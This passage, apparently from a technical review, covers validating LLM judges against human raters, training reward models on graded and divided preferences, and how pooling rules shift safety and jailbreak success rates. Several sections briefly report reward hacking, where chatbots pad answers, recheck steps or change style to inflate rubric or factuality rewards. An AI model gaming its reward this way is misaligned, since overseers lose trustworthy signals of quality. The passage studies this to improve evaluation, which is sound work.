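HCA is (2.00 × 1.00 + 0.67 × 1.00) / (2.00 × 2.00 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. This puts the judge 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement, by weighted distance. On the real "why" ratings, GPT-4 scored 0.87 and the three newer models scored between 0.75 and 0.80. On the conciseness of Java summaries, all three newer models scored below zero, so random scores would have been closer to people's ratings.

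HCA needs no pooled label and no thresholds for sorting items into groups, but it hides how a judge handles contested items. These made up half of the "why" ratings but got only 17% of the weight, and items like the last one in the example get none. This weighting makes sense for ranking judges on clear cases, but it is a poor basis for letting a judge replace people in safety work, where the contested items may be the important ones.

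A score above 1 also doesn't mean that the judge is better than people. Suppose all scores are equally common and people rated one item 3, 4 and 5. A judge that gives it a 4 gets an HCA of 4.3, because 4 is closer to people's ratings, on average, than those ratings are to each other, and random scores are nearly as close. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in code readability, where CodeVisionary scored 1.13 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.85, although Opus's alpha was less than half the human baseline. The researchers warn that random scoring and human agreement are too close on this benchmark to support a ranking.

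With three raters, removing one leaves a pool of two, so the matched baseline is hardly smoother than a comparison between individuals. The researchers consider four raters the minimum. They set the thresholds for the consensus groups by hand and differently for each benchmark, though a check without thresholds gave a similar pattern. Few items outside the commit messages were contested. The low-consensus group contained only 23 Java summaries and 68 Python summaries for content, and only nine pieces of code for readability.

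### Which people the judge should match

All of these comparisons depend on who is in the panel. SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 news summaries, has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' ratings.

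Carelessness among the crowdworkers probably doesn't explain the result, because their average ratings were reliable, which means they agreed with one another to some extent. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The two groups apparently valued different things in a summary. A matched baseline from either group would have been sound for that group but useless for the other, and correcting for random error wouldn't have revealed the difference.

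### A procedure for validating a judge

1. Decide what the scores will be used for, and recruit raters whose opinions matter for that use. If there are two such groups, such as doctors and patients, validate the judge against each separately and name the panel next to every result.

2. In a pilot, let raters tick every answer they find reasonable. If they often tick more than one, clarify the instructions and try again. If that doesn't help, collect response sets for all items, or forced answers for all items and response sets for a random 100. Give the judge the same form as the people.

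3. Get at least four ratings per item, and preferably six, so that one group of three can identify contested items while the other provides the comparison. For 200 items, six ratings each means 1,200 ratings. Keep them all, with an identifier for each rater.

4. Remove one person at a time and score both that person and the judge against the remaining raters. Using the same raters for both avoids giving the judge a slightly smoother target.

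5. Repeat this for items with high and low consensus, and report how many items are in each group. If the judge seems to beat people on contested items, put a person in its place and see whether the lead remains.

6. Finally, turn the scores into the decisions they will support, such as blocking a response, and count the errors in each direction.

If the judge falls short only on contested items, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* recommends keeping human raters for those. This is hard in daily use, because nobody knows that a new item is contested until several people have rated it, and the spread of the judge's own ratings is a weak guide. A more practical rule is to send people every item of the kinds that divided raters during validation, such as sarcasm or medical advice without context. People should also rate a small random sample of the rest, in case validation missed a kind.

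## Training reward models on graded and divided preferences

Coarse labels can cause more harm in training than in evaluation, because a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores learns from the labels' errors.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

### How votes become rewards

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

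P(A preferred to B) = σ(gap), where gap = *r*(A) − *r*(B) and σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*))

A gap of 0 means that raters split evenly, and a gap of 2 means that 88% prefer A. To train the reward model, developers minimise this loss over all votes:

loss = −ln σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected answer)

Suppose five raters compare the same two answers, and the model is free to choose any gap for the pair.

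| Votes | Best gap if every vote counts | Best gap after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for A, 2 for B | ln(3/2), about 0.41 | No limit |
| 4 for A, 1 for B | ln(4/1), about 1.39 | No limit |
| 5 for A, all of them slight preferences | No limit | No limit |

If all votes favour A, every increase in the gap between the two answers' scores lowers the loss. In practice the gap stays finite, because one network has to score every answer and developers end training after a few passes, but a wider gap would still lower the loss. When the label is set by majority vote, the same is true even for a 3–2 split.

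Bradley-Terry therefore treats unanimous votes as a sign of a strong preference. That is reasonable if each vote reflects the true difference between the answers plus random error, since raters seldom misjudge a large difference. It goes wrong when the difference is small but everyone notices it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so Bradley-Terry would treat the corrections as equally important. They add that real datasets typically contain only one vote per pair, so there is no split in the votes to learn from.

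### How often raters split, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only pooled labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, saying which answer they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counted a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

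Researchers called a pair of answers diverging if raters favoured opposite answers and at least one of them expressed a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The researchers restored the high-disagreement samples that the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out. Anyone who trained on that release used data that understated how much the raters disagreed.

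The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the rating forms differed. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs using both separate ratings and comparisons, at different times. Agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for separate ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but only about a quarter of the strongly disputed pairs were disputed on both forms.

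Zhang and colleagues also sorted examples of diverging pairs by cause. A pair could have several, and the table shows the main ones.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
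| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as style or an underspecified prompt. The researchers concluded that most splits come from personal preferences rather than careless rating. Three of them labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 new examples per dataset and agreed fairly well (alphas of 0.68 and 0.62). But almost any two answers differ in length, so it is easy to attribute a split to length afterwards. Repeat ratings would better test how many splits are stable.

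### Reward models that ignore the split

Zhang and colleagues then trained several reward models on this data. One, trained on pooled labels, predicted the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. Ideally, its predictions for two answers would be far apart when raters agreed on a winner and close together when raters were divided.

| Pairs | Average gap between the two predictions |
|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
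| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The score gap was only 15% smaller for the most divided pairs than for pairs raters agreed on. Training on every vote instead of the pooled label made the gaps smaller overall, but the models still scored divided pairs much like agreed ones.

LLM judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, an LLM judge named a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When people were divided over whether a chatbot should have complied or refused, the judge picked the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer whose chatbot consistently refuses in disputed cases would therefore get a worse score for that policy.

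As an alternative, the researchers trained models that predict both a mean and a spread for each answer's reward. The difference between two rewards then also has a mean and a spread, and fixed cut-offs turn it into votes. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Suppose the difference averages 0.3 in favour of A for two pairs of answers, so that an ordinary reward model would give a difference of 0.3 for both. If the first pair has a spread of 0.3, about 74% of raters should call it a tie and practically nobody should significantly prefer B. If the second has a spread of 2, 27% should significantly prefer A and 18% should significantly prefer B.

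The researchers used AUROC to test whether such models can spot diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of all five ratings | not applicable | 0.648 |

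The best distributional model gained about 0.16 on each dataset. The mean-and-spread model was also as good as Bradley-Terry at predicting which answer raters preferred, while the model of all five ratings was about two points worse.

The comparison somewhat overstates the new models' advantage, because the researchers treated the ordinary models' small gaps as a sign of disagreement, and this rule did worse than guessing. With Nemotron, a large published reward model, it scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Treating *large* gaps as the sign of disagreement would have scored 0.600, close to the new method's 0.615, although nobody would have known to do this in advance. Very different answers may produce both large gaps and divided opinions.

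A method that detects divided pairs with an AUROC of 0.65 is also too unreliable to remove them automatically. It is more useful for deciding which pairs to show to additional raters.

### Turning strength labels into reward gaps

Many datasets record how much better the preferred answer is, and developers have tried several ways to use this information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three existing methods with a new one based on ordinal regression, the standard statistical method for ordered labels. In the table, *s* is the reward gap between A and B, and all raters agree that A is "slightly better".

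| Method | Loss for each vote | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(*s*) | No limit |
| Margin | −ln σ(*s* − 1) | No limit |
| Weighted loss | −1 × ln σ(*s*) | No limit |
| Soft label | −0.75 ln σ(*s*) − 0.25 ln σ(−*s*) | ln 3, about 1.10 |
| Ordinal regression | −ln[σ(*c*(2) − *s*) − σ(*c*(1) − *s*)] | Halfway between *c*(1) and *c*(2) |

The margin and the weight both rise from 1 to 3 for "significantly better". Strong preferences therefore have more influence, but a unanimous slight preference still pushes the reward gap up without limit. Soft labels prevent this by treating "slightly better" as a 75% chance that a rater prefers A. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand and must choose them again whenever the labels change.

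Their own method applies the cut-off model of ratings to the gap between two answers, and it learns the cut-offs together with the rewards. In the formula, *c*(1) and *c*(2) are the lower and upper cut-offs for "slightly better". HelpSteer2 has seven labels for a comparison, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", so there are six cut-offs. Suppose they are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. For a pair with a gap of 1, the model then predicts these votes:

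| Vote | Probability |
|---|---|
| A is significantly better | 12% |
| A is better | 26% |
| A is slightly better | 24% |
| Tie | 20% |
| B is better to any degree | 18% |

If the cut-offs are learned, training could keep increasing the rewards and cut-offs forever. Once every reward gap lies between the right cut-offs, multiplying all rewards and cut-offs by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty for large cut-offs.

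They trained reward models from three open language models on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks, for 12 comparisons in all. The version with symmetric cut-offs, which treats preferences for A and B alike, had the highest total score in seven. Averaged over all 12, it scored 1.8 points higher than weighted losses, 2.0 higher than margins and 4.3 higher than soft labels. But its average lead over the best of these three older methods in each comparison was only 0.2 points. The new method is a sensible default that saves some tuning, and the evidence that it ranks responses better is modest.

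The paper's most striking result is that, with one of the language models, ordinal regression cut the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. The number of such pairs fell from 433 to 282. Some of the drop in the gap may only reflect a smaller reward scale. Bradley-Terry rewards can grow without limit, while the penalty keeps the ordinal regression rewards small, so the gaps on correctly ranked pairs have probably shrunk too. Dividing the average gap on wrong pairs by the average gap on correct ones, for each method, would show how much of the drop is due to scale.

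Strength predictions are better evidence that the labels add information. On 448 test pairs, the new model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. The best of the older reward models, with cut-offs fitted after training, came within one step for 48.7% of pairs. Random guessing among seven equally likely labels would do so for 39%.

Learned cut-offs also protect against a habit that raters share, such as calling every "slight" preference a clear one. When the researchers shifted every label by one step, the average score on RewardBench hardly changed, because the cut-offs adjusted to compensate.

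Ordinal regression doesn't protect against divided raters. With the invented cut-offs above, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is 2.25 if five raters all call A "better". If three call A "significantly better" and two call B "significantly better", it is about 2.3. The model therefore treats a 3–2 split between strong opposing preferences like a unanimous clear preference, whereas Bradley-Terry with all five votes would give the split a gap of only 0.41. Ordinal regression assumes a fixed amount of random error around a single gap, so it fits a large gap to account for the three strong votes for A and treats the two votes for B as errors. A team with divided raters has to model the spread of the ratings as well as the strength of the preference.

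### Asking what an improvement is worth

Strength labels are still ordinal feedback, so they don't measure how many slight improvements are worth one significant improvement. Cardinal feedback puts improvements on a scale where the distances between values are meaningful, such as money.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need such a scale because training involves trade-offs between prompts. In their example, model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units. Model B's answers to two other prompts are slightly better, by 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 units overall.

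No training method that uses only ordinal comparisons between answers can always find the best model. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one and the second better on the other. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but each cares more about a different prompt. Their comparison data is identical, so any such method must choose the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

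The theorem covers labels that record only which answer is better, but the argument also works for strength labels, because the two developers' data is still identical if both call both improvements "significant". The theorem doesn't show how often this causes a bad choice in practice. If the same model does better on both the important and the unimportant prompts, comparisons are enough.

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 cardinal judgments by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. The labelers informally reported that naming an amount made each judgment take about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 55.9% less squared error than a model trained only on the comparisons. Some of this difference is expected, because only the first model was trained to predict amounts, and the second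 model's Bradley-Terry score gaps have no monetary unit.

In the next experiment, a fairer test, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. Training on the amounts picked a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons. But the amounts and the overall verdict came from the same person, who could see all three prompts, so the result shows only that people's amounts fit their own overall preferences.

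Finally, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the real data. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer chosen | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
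| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This is the expected pattern, with better results on important pairs and worse results on style. The gains are small, though, since the 55% relative rise on Arena-Hard amounts to only about two more wins per 100 contests. Average reward rose by 50% in a simulation, a much larger gain, but there the amounts came directly from the reward model that also scored the result, and human labelers wouldn't be that exact.

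One of the method's three limitations is that nobody actually paid the amounts. This doesn't matter if labelers overstate every amount by the same factor, because only the ratios matter. But if they overstate more for causes that sound worthy, such as safety, the trade-offs will be wrong.

The researchers also divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. Like z-scores, this is fair only if all labelers saw comparable items. Suppose two labelers would each pay $10 to fix the same medical error, but the first has a standard deviation of $2 and the second, who saw more serious errors, has a standard deviation of $10. After the division, the same fix counts as 5 for the first labeler and 1 for the second.

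Finally, the theory covers only one person's preferences, which Whitfill and Slocum interpret as the developer's. They explicitly set aside how to combine many people's preferences. If three people would pay $4 for answer A and two would pay $6 for answer B, each side totals $12 and the average is a tie. Cardinal feedback can therefore hide a split as thoroughly as a majority vote does. Someone still has to decide whose amounts count when many groups use the same chatbot.

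### When every answer gets the same score

After building a reward, many developers train the chatbot with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The chatbot writes several answers to one prompt, often eight, and each answer gets a reward. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

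Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the chatbot learns nothing from that prompt. With pass/fail rewards, this often happens when a prompt is too easy or too hard.

| Share of answers that pass | Chance that all eight get the same label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
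| 20% or 80% | 17% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% |

In an extreme case, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied eight reward formulas to the same judge outputs for a chatbot's 6,000 answers. Only 21 answers passed under the pass/fail formula. The answers were in 1,000 groups of six, so at most 21 groups contained a passing answer and could have helped train the chatbot. A reward proportional to the rubric score was above zero for 62% of answers. An easier pass mark would also have reduced the problem, so the result is a stronger argument against a strict pass/fail reward than against pass/fail in general.

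Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on training in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. An LLM judge checked each answer against several criteria, marking each criterion true or false or scoring it from 0 to 10. Scores reduced the share of tied answers in all eight settings. The chatbots trained on scores did better in 10 of 16 test comparisons, but this is weak evidence, because a result at least that good would occur 23% of the time if the two methods were equally good. With the stronger judge, the chatbots trained on scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. The true/false reward also wasn't very coarse, because it was a weighted sum over several criteria.

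The stronger judge's scores were less accurate than its true/false verdicts when measured against the majority vote of three larger models. A reward that distinguishes between more answers can apparently be more useful for training even if its individual judgments are slightly less accurate.

Averaging over a judge's score probabilities is another way to break ties. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small chatbot on medical questions with two judges and dropped answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. Replacing whole-number scores with these averages raised the HealthBench result from 0.295 to 0.364. But the study's results vary a lot for no obvious reason. With another pair of judges, the chatbot scored 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 when the filter dropped 2% of answers and 0.330 when it dropped 5%. Swings this large suggest that chance differences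 between training runs explain part of the gain from averaging.

Liu and colleagues warn that dropping disputed answers could also remove cases in which one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses.

### How GRPO erases strength

Even when rewards break ties, GRPO doesn't use the size of the difference. If seven answers get a reward of 0 and one gets 1, the best answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65. If the best answer gets 0.025 instead, its advantage is the same, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the reward.

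*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem for a system that recommends items, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. An item named by one person out of 40 can get the same advantage as one named by all 40. The paper calls this a worst case. One of its chatbots trained well on such rewards after the researchers controlled answer length.

Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation would also undo much of the benefit of cardinal feedback. Avoiding the medical error worth 100 units and improving the style by 0.2 units would each produce an advantage of 2.65 if one in eight answers to the prompt succeeded. Dividing by the standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts is therefore better for cardinal feedback, because it keeps the prompts' relative importance.

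### When finer rewards make training worse

Fine-grained scores can also rate equally good answers differently. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a question with several correct answers. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who didn't, got −18.8. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer Djokovic to Farah, though both are correct, and to prefer Sock, a wrong answer, to Farah.

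Viswanathan and colleagues solve this by making the scores coarser. They run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off, measure how much its scores vary, and give the same score to answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. In tests on mathematics and instruction following, training on the merged scores was never significantly worse than training on the original ones and was often much better. Their theory assumes that answers fall into a limited number of quality levels, which is a better fit for answers to the Wimbledon question than for essays.

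Other experiments also suggest that coarser rewards can help. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic chatbots, coarser rewards from the same reward model gave better results and delayed reward hacking, in which a chatbot finds ways to raise its reward without improving. *CoRPO* (2025) replaced a judge's 0–10 scale with four values, which raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56. But the four values were −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the middle step was twice as large as the others, and the improvement may come from that step as much as from the smaller number of values.

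The best evidence for a strict binary reward concerns false statements. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer a 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved documents, and a 0 otherwise. In long answers, this cut the share of false claims from 76.2% to 45.8%. A continuous reward, based on the share of claims that documents supported, cut it to 51.7%. The two rewards differed more in their side effects on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, where scores fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with the continuous one.

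Chen and colleagues explain that partial credit lets a chatbot raise its score through changes in style that mislead the scorer. Padding can also raise a graded score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a graded factuality reward rose as answers included more claims that were true but irrelevant. However, the two rewards that Chen and colleagues compared also differed in method. The binary reward checked the whole answer for contradictions, while the graded one extracted individual claims and looked for support. Their experiment therefore supports that particular binary check more than binary rewards in general.

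A reward built from pass/fail items can still be exploited if the items add up to a score that the model can inflate. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found that 48.1% of a rubric-trained model's answers to competition mathematics problems got stuck rewriting and rechecking earlier steps, because the rubric rewarded visible effort. Crediting each item only to the step it concerned reduced this to 26.5%. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, saw research plans grow much longer in early experiments, since a longer plan is more likely to satisfy more items, so they strictly limited the length of the final plan.

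These results are less contradictory than they look. Finer rewards help when pass/fail scoring leaves the answers in most groups tied and the extra detail reflects quality, but they hurt when that detail is noise or something the chatbot can easily produce.

### Checking a reward before training

A pilot can show which of these problems a team has. The team can sample eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts and count the prompts whose answers receive different rewards. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses the share of such prompts to measure how much data GRPO can learn from. If the share is low, the team can add criteria, use a finer scale or choose prompts of more suitable difficulty.

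It should then have the judge score the same answers again, and merge scores that are no further apart than the judge's two scores for the same answer usually are.

A team training a reward model on human comparisons should keep every vote and strength label, so that it can model the spread and compare pooled labels with individual ones. During training, people should compare pairs of new answers to which the reward model gives very different scores. A reward model that was accurate on the original chatbot's answers may fail once the chatbot has learned what raises its score.

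## Reporting safety results when raters are split

A safety test often ends in one percentage, such as "2% of responses were unsafe". To calculate it, a team has to choose a set of prompts, a question for the raters, a cut-off between safe and unsafe, and a rule for pooling the raters' answers, and each choice can change the conclusion.

Suppose nine people rate a chatbot's responses, and four call every response unsafe while the other five call every response safe. The unsafe rate is 0% by majority vote but 44% when averaged across raters. If one of the five switched to calling every response unsafe, the majority figure would jump to 100%, while the average would rise only to 56%. Now suppose all nine agree on which of a second chatbot's responses are unsafe, and these make up 20% of the total. Its unsafe rate is 20% by both methods. Compared with the first chatbot under the original split,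 it looks worse by majority vote (20% against 0%) but better by the average (20% against 44%).

### One set of votes, six unsafe rates

Real votes can be almost as sensitive to the pooling rule. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) started from a public collection of AI-generated images that people had submitted as unsafe. Five raters trained in safety policy had voted on each image and its prompt. The researchers selected 1,000 of these pairs for a new study, favouring those that had divided the trained raters. They also published how many pairs received each number of "unsafe" votes, which is enough to calculate the unsafe rate under any pooling rule.

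| Rule for calling a pair unsafe | All 5,219 pairs | The 1,000 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five votes | 66% | 63% |
| At least two votes | 58% | 41% |
| At least three votes (a majority) | 53% | 24% |
| At least four votes | 50% | 11% |
| All five votes | 44% | 5.5% |
| Average share of "unsafe" votes | 54% | 29% |

(The paper's text describes 366 of the selected pairs as unanimously unsafe, but its table shows that these pairs got no "unsafe" votes at all.)

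The rule matters much more for the selected pairs because many of them are borderline. The choice of prompts also matters, since the majority rate is 53% for the full collection and 24% for the selected pairs. A rate from a test full of borderline cases is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, and it isn't comparable with a rate from a test of clear cases.

With numeric scores, a team must also choose whether to average the scores before or after applying the cut-off. For example, if five raters score a response 40, 40, 40, 90 and 90, and scores above 50 count as unsafe, the average of 60 makes the response unsafe, but three of the five raters would call it safe.

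*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a safety patch for open models, uses the majority vote of three LLM judges and gives a reasonable defence of it. The judges only decide whether a model refused or complied, and the paper reports how often they agreed. It treats the exact percentages as "directional" and bases its claims on improvements over the unpatched model. But a majority vote can also exaggerate improvements. If a patch reduces the "unsafe" votes on every response from two of three to one, the share of responses rated unsafe by majority falls from 100% to 0%, while the average share of unsafe votes falls only from 67% to 33%.

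### Harm ratings from 0 to 100

Researchers need many people's finer ratings of the same items to see what a safe/unsafe label leaves out. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). A language model had rewritten existing test prompts at eleven levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly from the middle levels. People's ratings varied most for prompts written to be moderately to fairly harmful. One such prompt asked which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

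The researchers then compared models' predictions with human ratings on 50 of the prompts. The errors below are average distances on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.25 means 25 points on the original scale. WildGuard is a model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| WildGuard's safe/unsafe label | 0.403 |
| Random guesses | 0.386 |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.364 |
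| GPT-4.1 without examples | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 with 100 average ratings as examples | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 with 100 of the individual rater's own ratings | 0.196 |

WildGuard's labels did worse than random guesses, but this measure heavily penalizes any yes/no label when the rating is near the middle of the scale. A label counts as 0 or 1, so it misses a rating of 50 out of 100 by 0.5 either way, while a random number between 0 and 1 misses it by 0.25 on average. The result therefore doesn't mean that WildGuard can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Comparing its labels with its probabilities is more informative, because both come from the same model and using the label instead of the probability adds 0.039 to the error.

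Fitting GPT-4.1 to individual raters rather than to their average reduced its error by about six points on the 100-point scale. Part of this gain may come from learning how each person uses the scale. Someone who never gives a rating above 60 becomes easier to predict after 100 examples, even if they rank the prompts in the same order as everyone else.

Knowing who the raters are is much less useful than having their ratings. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

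The study over-sampled borderline prompts, so it can't show how much disagreement a typical safety test hides. All the raters were from the US, and all the prompts were in English. No rater gave both a yes/no answer and a number, so the study also can't show how far apart two people's scores tend to be when both would answer "unsafe".

### Experts, crowds and demographic groups

The unsafe rate also depends on which ratings are counted. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) published ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited 123 US raters and removed 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 each rated every conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The unsafe rate is about 35% if the unsure ratings are left out and 39% if they are counted as unsafe.

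The form probably raised the rate of unsafe labels. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" labeled the conversation unsafe. If a rater had a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, independently of the others, about 15% of that rater's harmless conversations would be labeled unsafe.

Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. Experts chose "unsafe" where the crowd chose "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. The experts' unsafe rate was therefore 26 percentage points higher than the crowd's.

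For images, the crowd was often stricter than the trained raters. Rastogi and colleagues recruited about 630 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the 1,000 selected pairs from 0 to 4. For about a quarter of the images, most trained raters had voted "safe" but the crowd found the image unsafe, especially when the problem was a stereotype or another form of bias. So a team can't assume that trained raters will be more cautious.

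Ratings varied between demographic groups even on images that the trained raters had judged unanimously. When all five trained raters had said "safe", South Asian women aged 44 and over gave higher harm scores to many images, while white men aged 18 to 27 mostly agreed with the trained raters. When all five had said "unsafe", East Asian men aged 18 to 27 gave lower scores than Black women of the same age. But each of the 30 groups had only about 20 people, and usually only one person from a group rated any given image. Some groups would differ noticeably by chance, so these examples are weaker evidence about these particular groups than about the general possibility that unanimous trained raters can hide disagreement.

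Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, estimated how such differences affect a test with five raters. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that the group would probably flag and the others would pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, the count was 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category, or about 6%.

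Raters disagreed about as much within demographic groups as across them. Agreement was 0.24 among all raters, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.23 to 0.27 within single age, gender or ethnic groups. Black raters aged 18 to 27 were an exception, with agreement of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with others. The wording of the question mattered more than the rater's gender. Men averaged 0.85 for "how harmful to you" and 1.24 for "how harmful to others", and women averaged 1.08 and 1.33.

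These results support a narrower criticism of majority voting than some researchers make. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, concludes that majority votes typically favour a Western, white, male perspective. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. A majority vote loses such judgments, but separate averages for each group would lose them too, because people within a group disagree almost as much as people in general. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, used only three annotators per post, so it can't show whether a 2–1 split reflects a different threshold or one person's misreading.

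Two evaluations can also report nearly the same rate while flagging different items. In the 2025 paper, the trained raters' majority vote labeled 24% of the images unsafe, and two automatic classifiers labeled 25% and 34% unsafe. All three agreed on only 9% of images as unsafe and on 51% as safe. So about 24% of the images, half of all those flagged, were flagged by only one of the three.

### When partial success counts as success

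Tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, usually report an attack success rate. An evaluator, often an LLM judge, decides whether each response complies with the harmful request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six common evaluators. Four give a yes/no verdict, and the other two, JADES and StrongReject, give a score from 0 to 1 that a cut-off turns into a verdict.

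With two labels, JADES counts a response as a success if it scores at least 0.25. With three labels, it also uses a cut-off at 0.75 to separate partial from full success. The human labels in one of the two datasets had the same three levels, and Mu merged "partially successful" with "successful". Merging them is sensible if even partial help is dangerous, but it can change which model looks safer. Suppose model A scores 0.3 in 40% of attempts, model B scores 0.9 in 15% of attempts, and both score 0 in the rest. With a cut-off of 0.25, the success rates are 40% for A and 15% for B, so B looks safer. With a cut-off of 0.75, they are 0% and 15%, so A looks safer.

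The evaluators' mistakes also affect the rate. The second dataset contains 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people labelled 73 as successes. The counts below follow from the accuracy and F1 scores that Mu reports, plus precision or the false alarm rate where needed.

| Evaluator | Marked as success | Wrongly marked | Missed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | – | – | 22.1% |
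| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 80 | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

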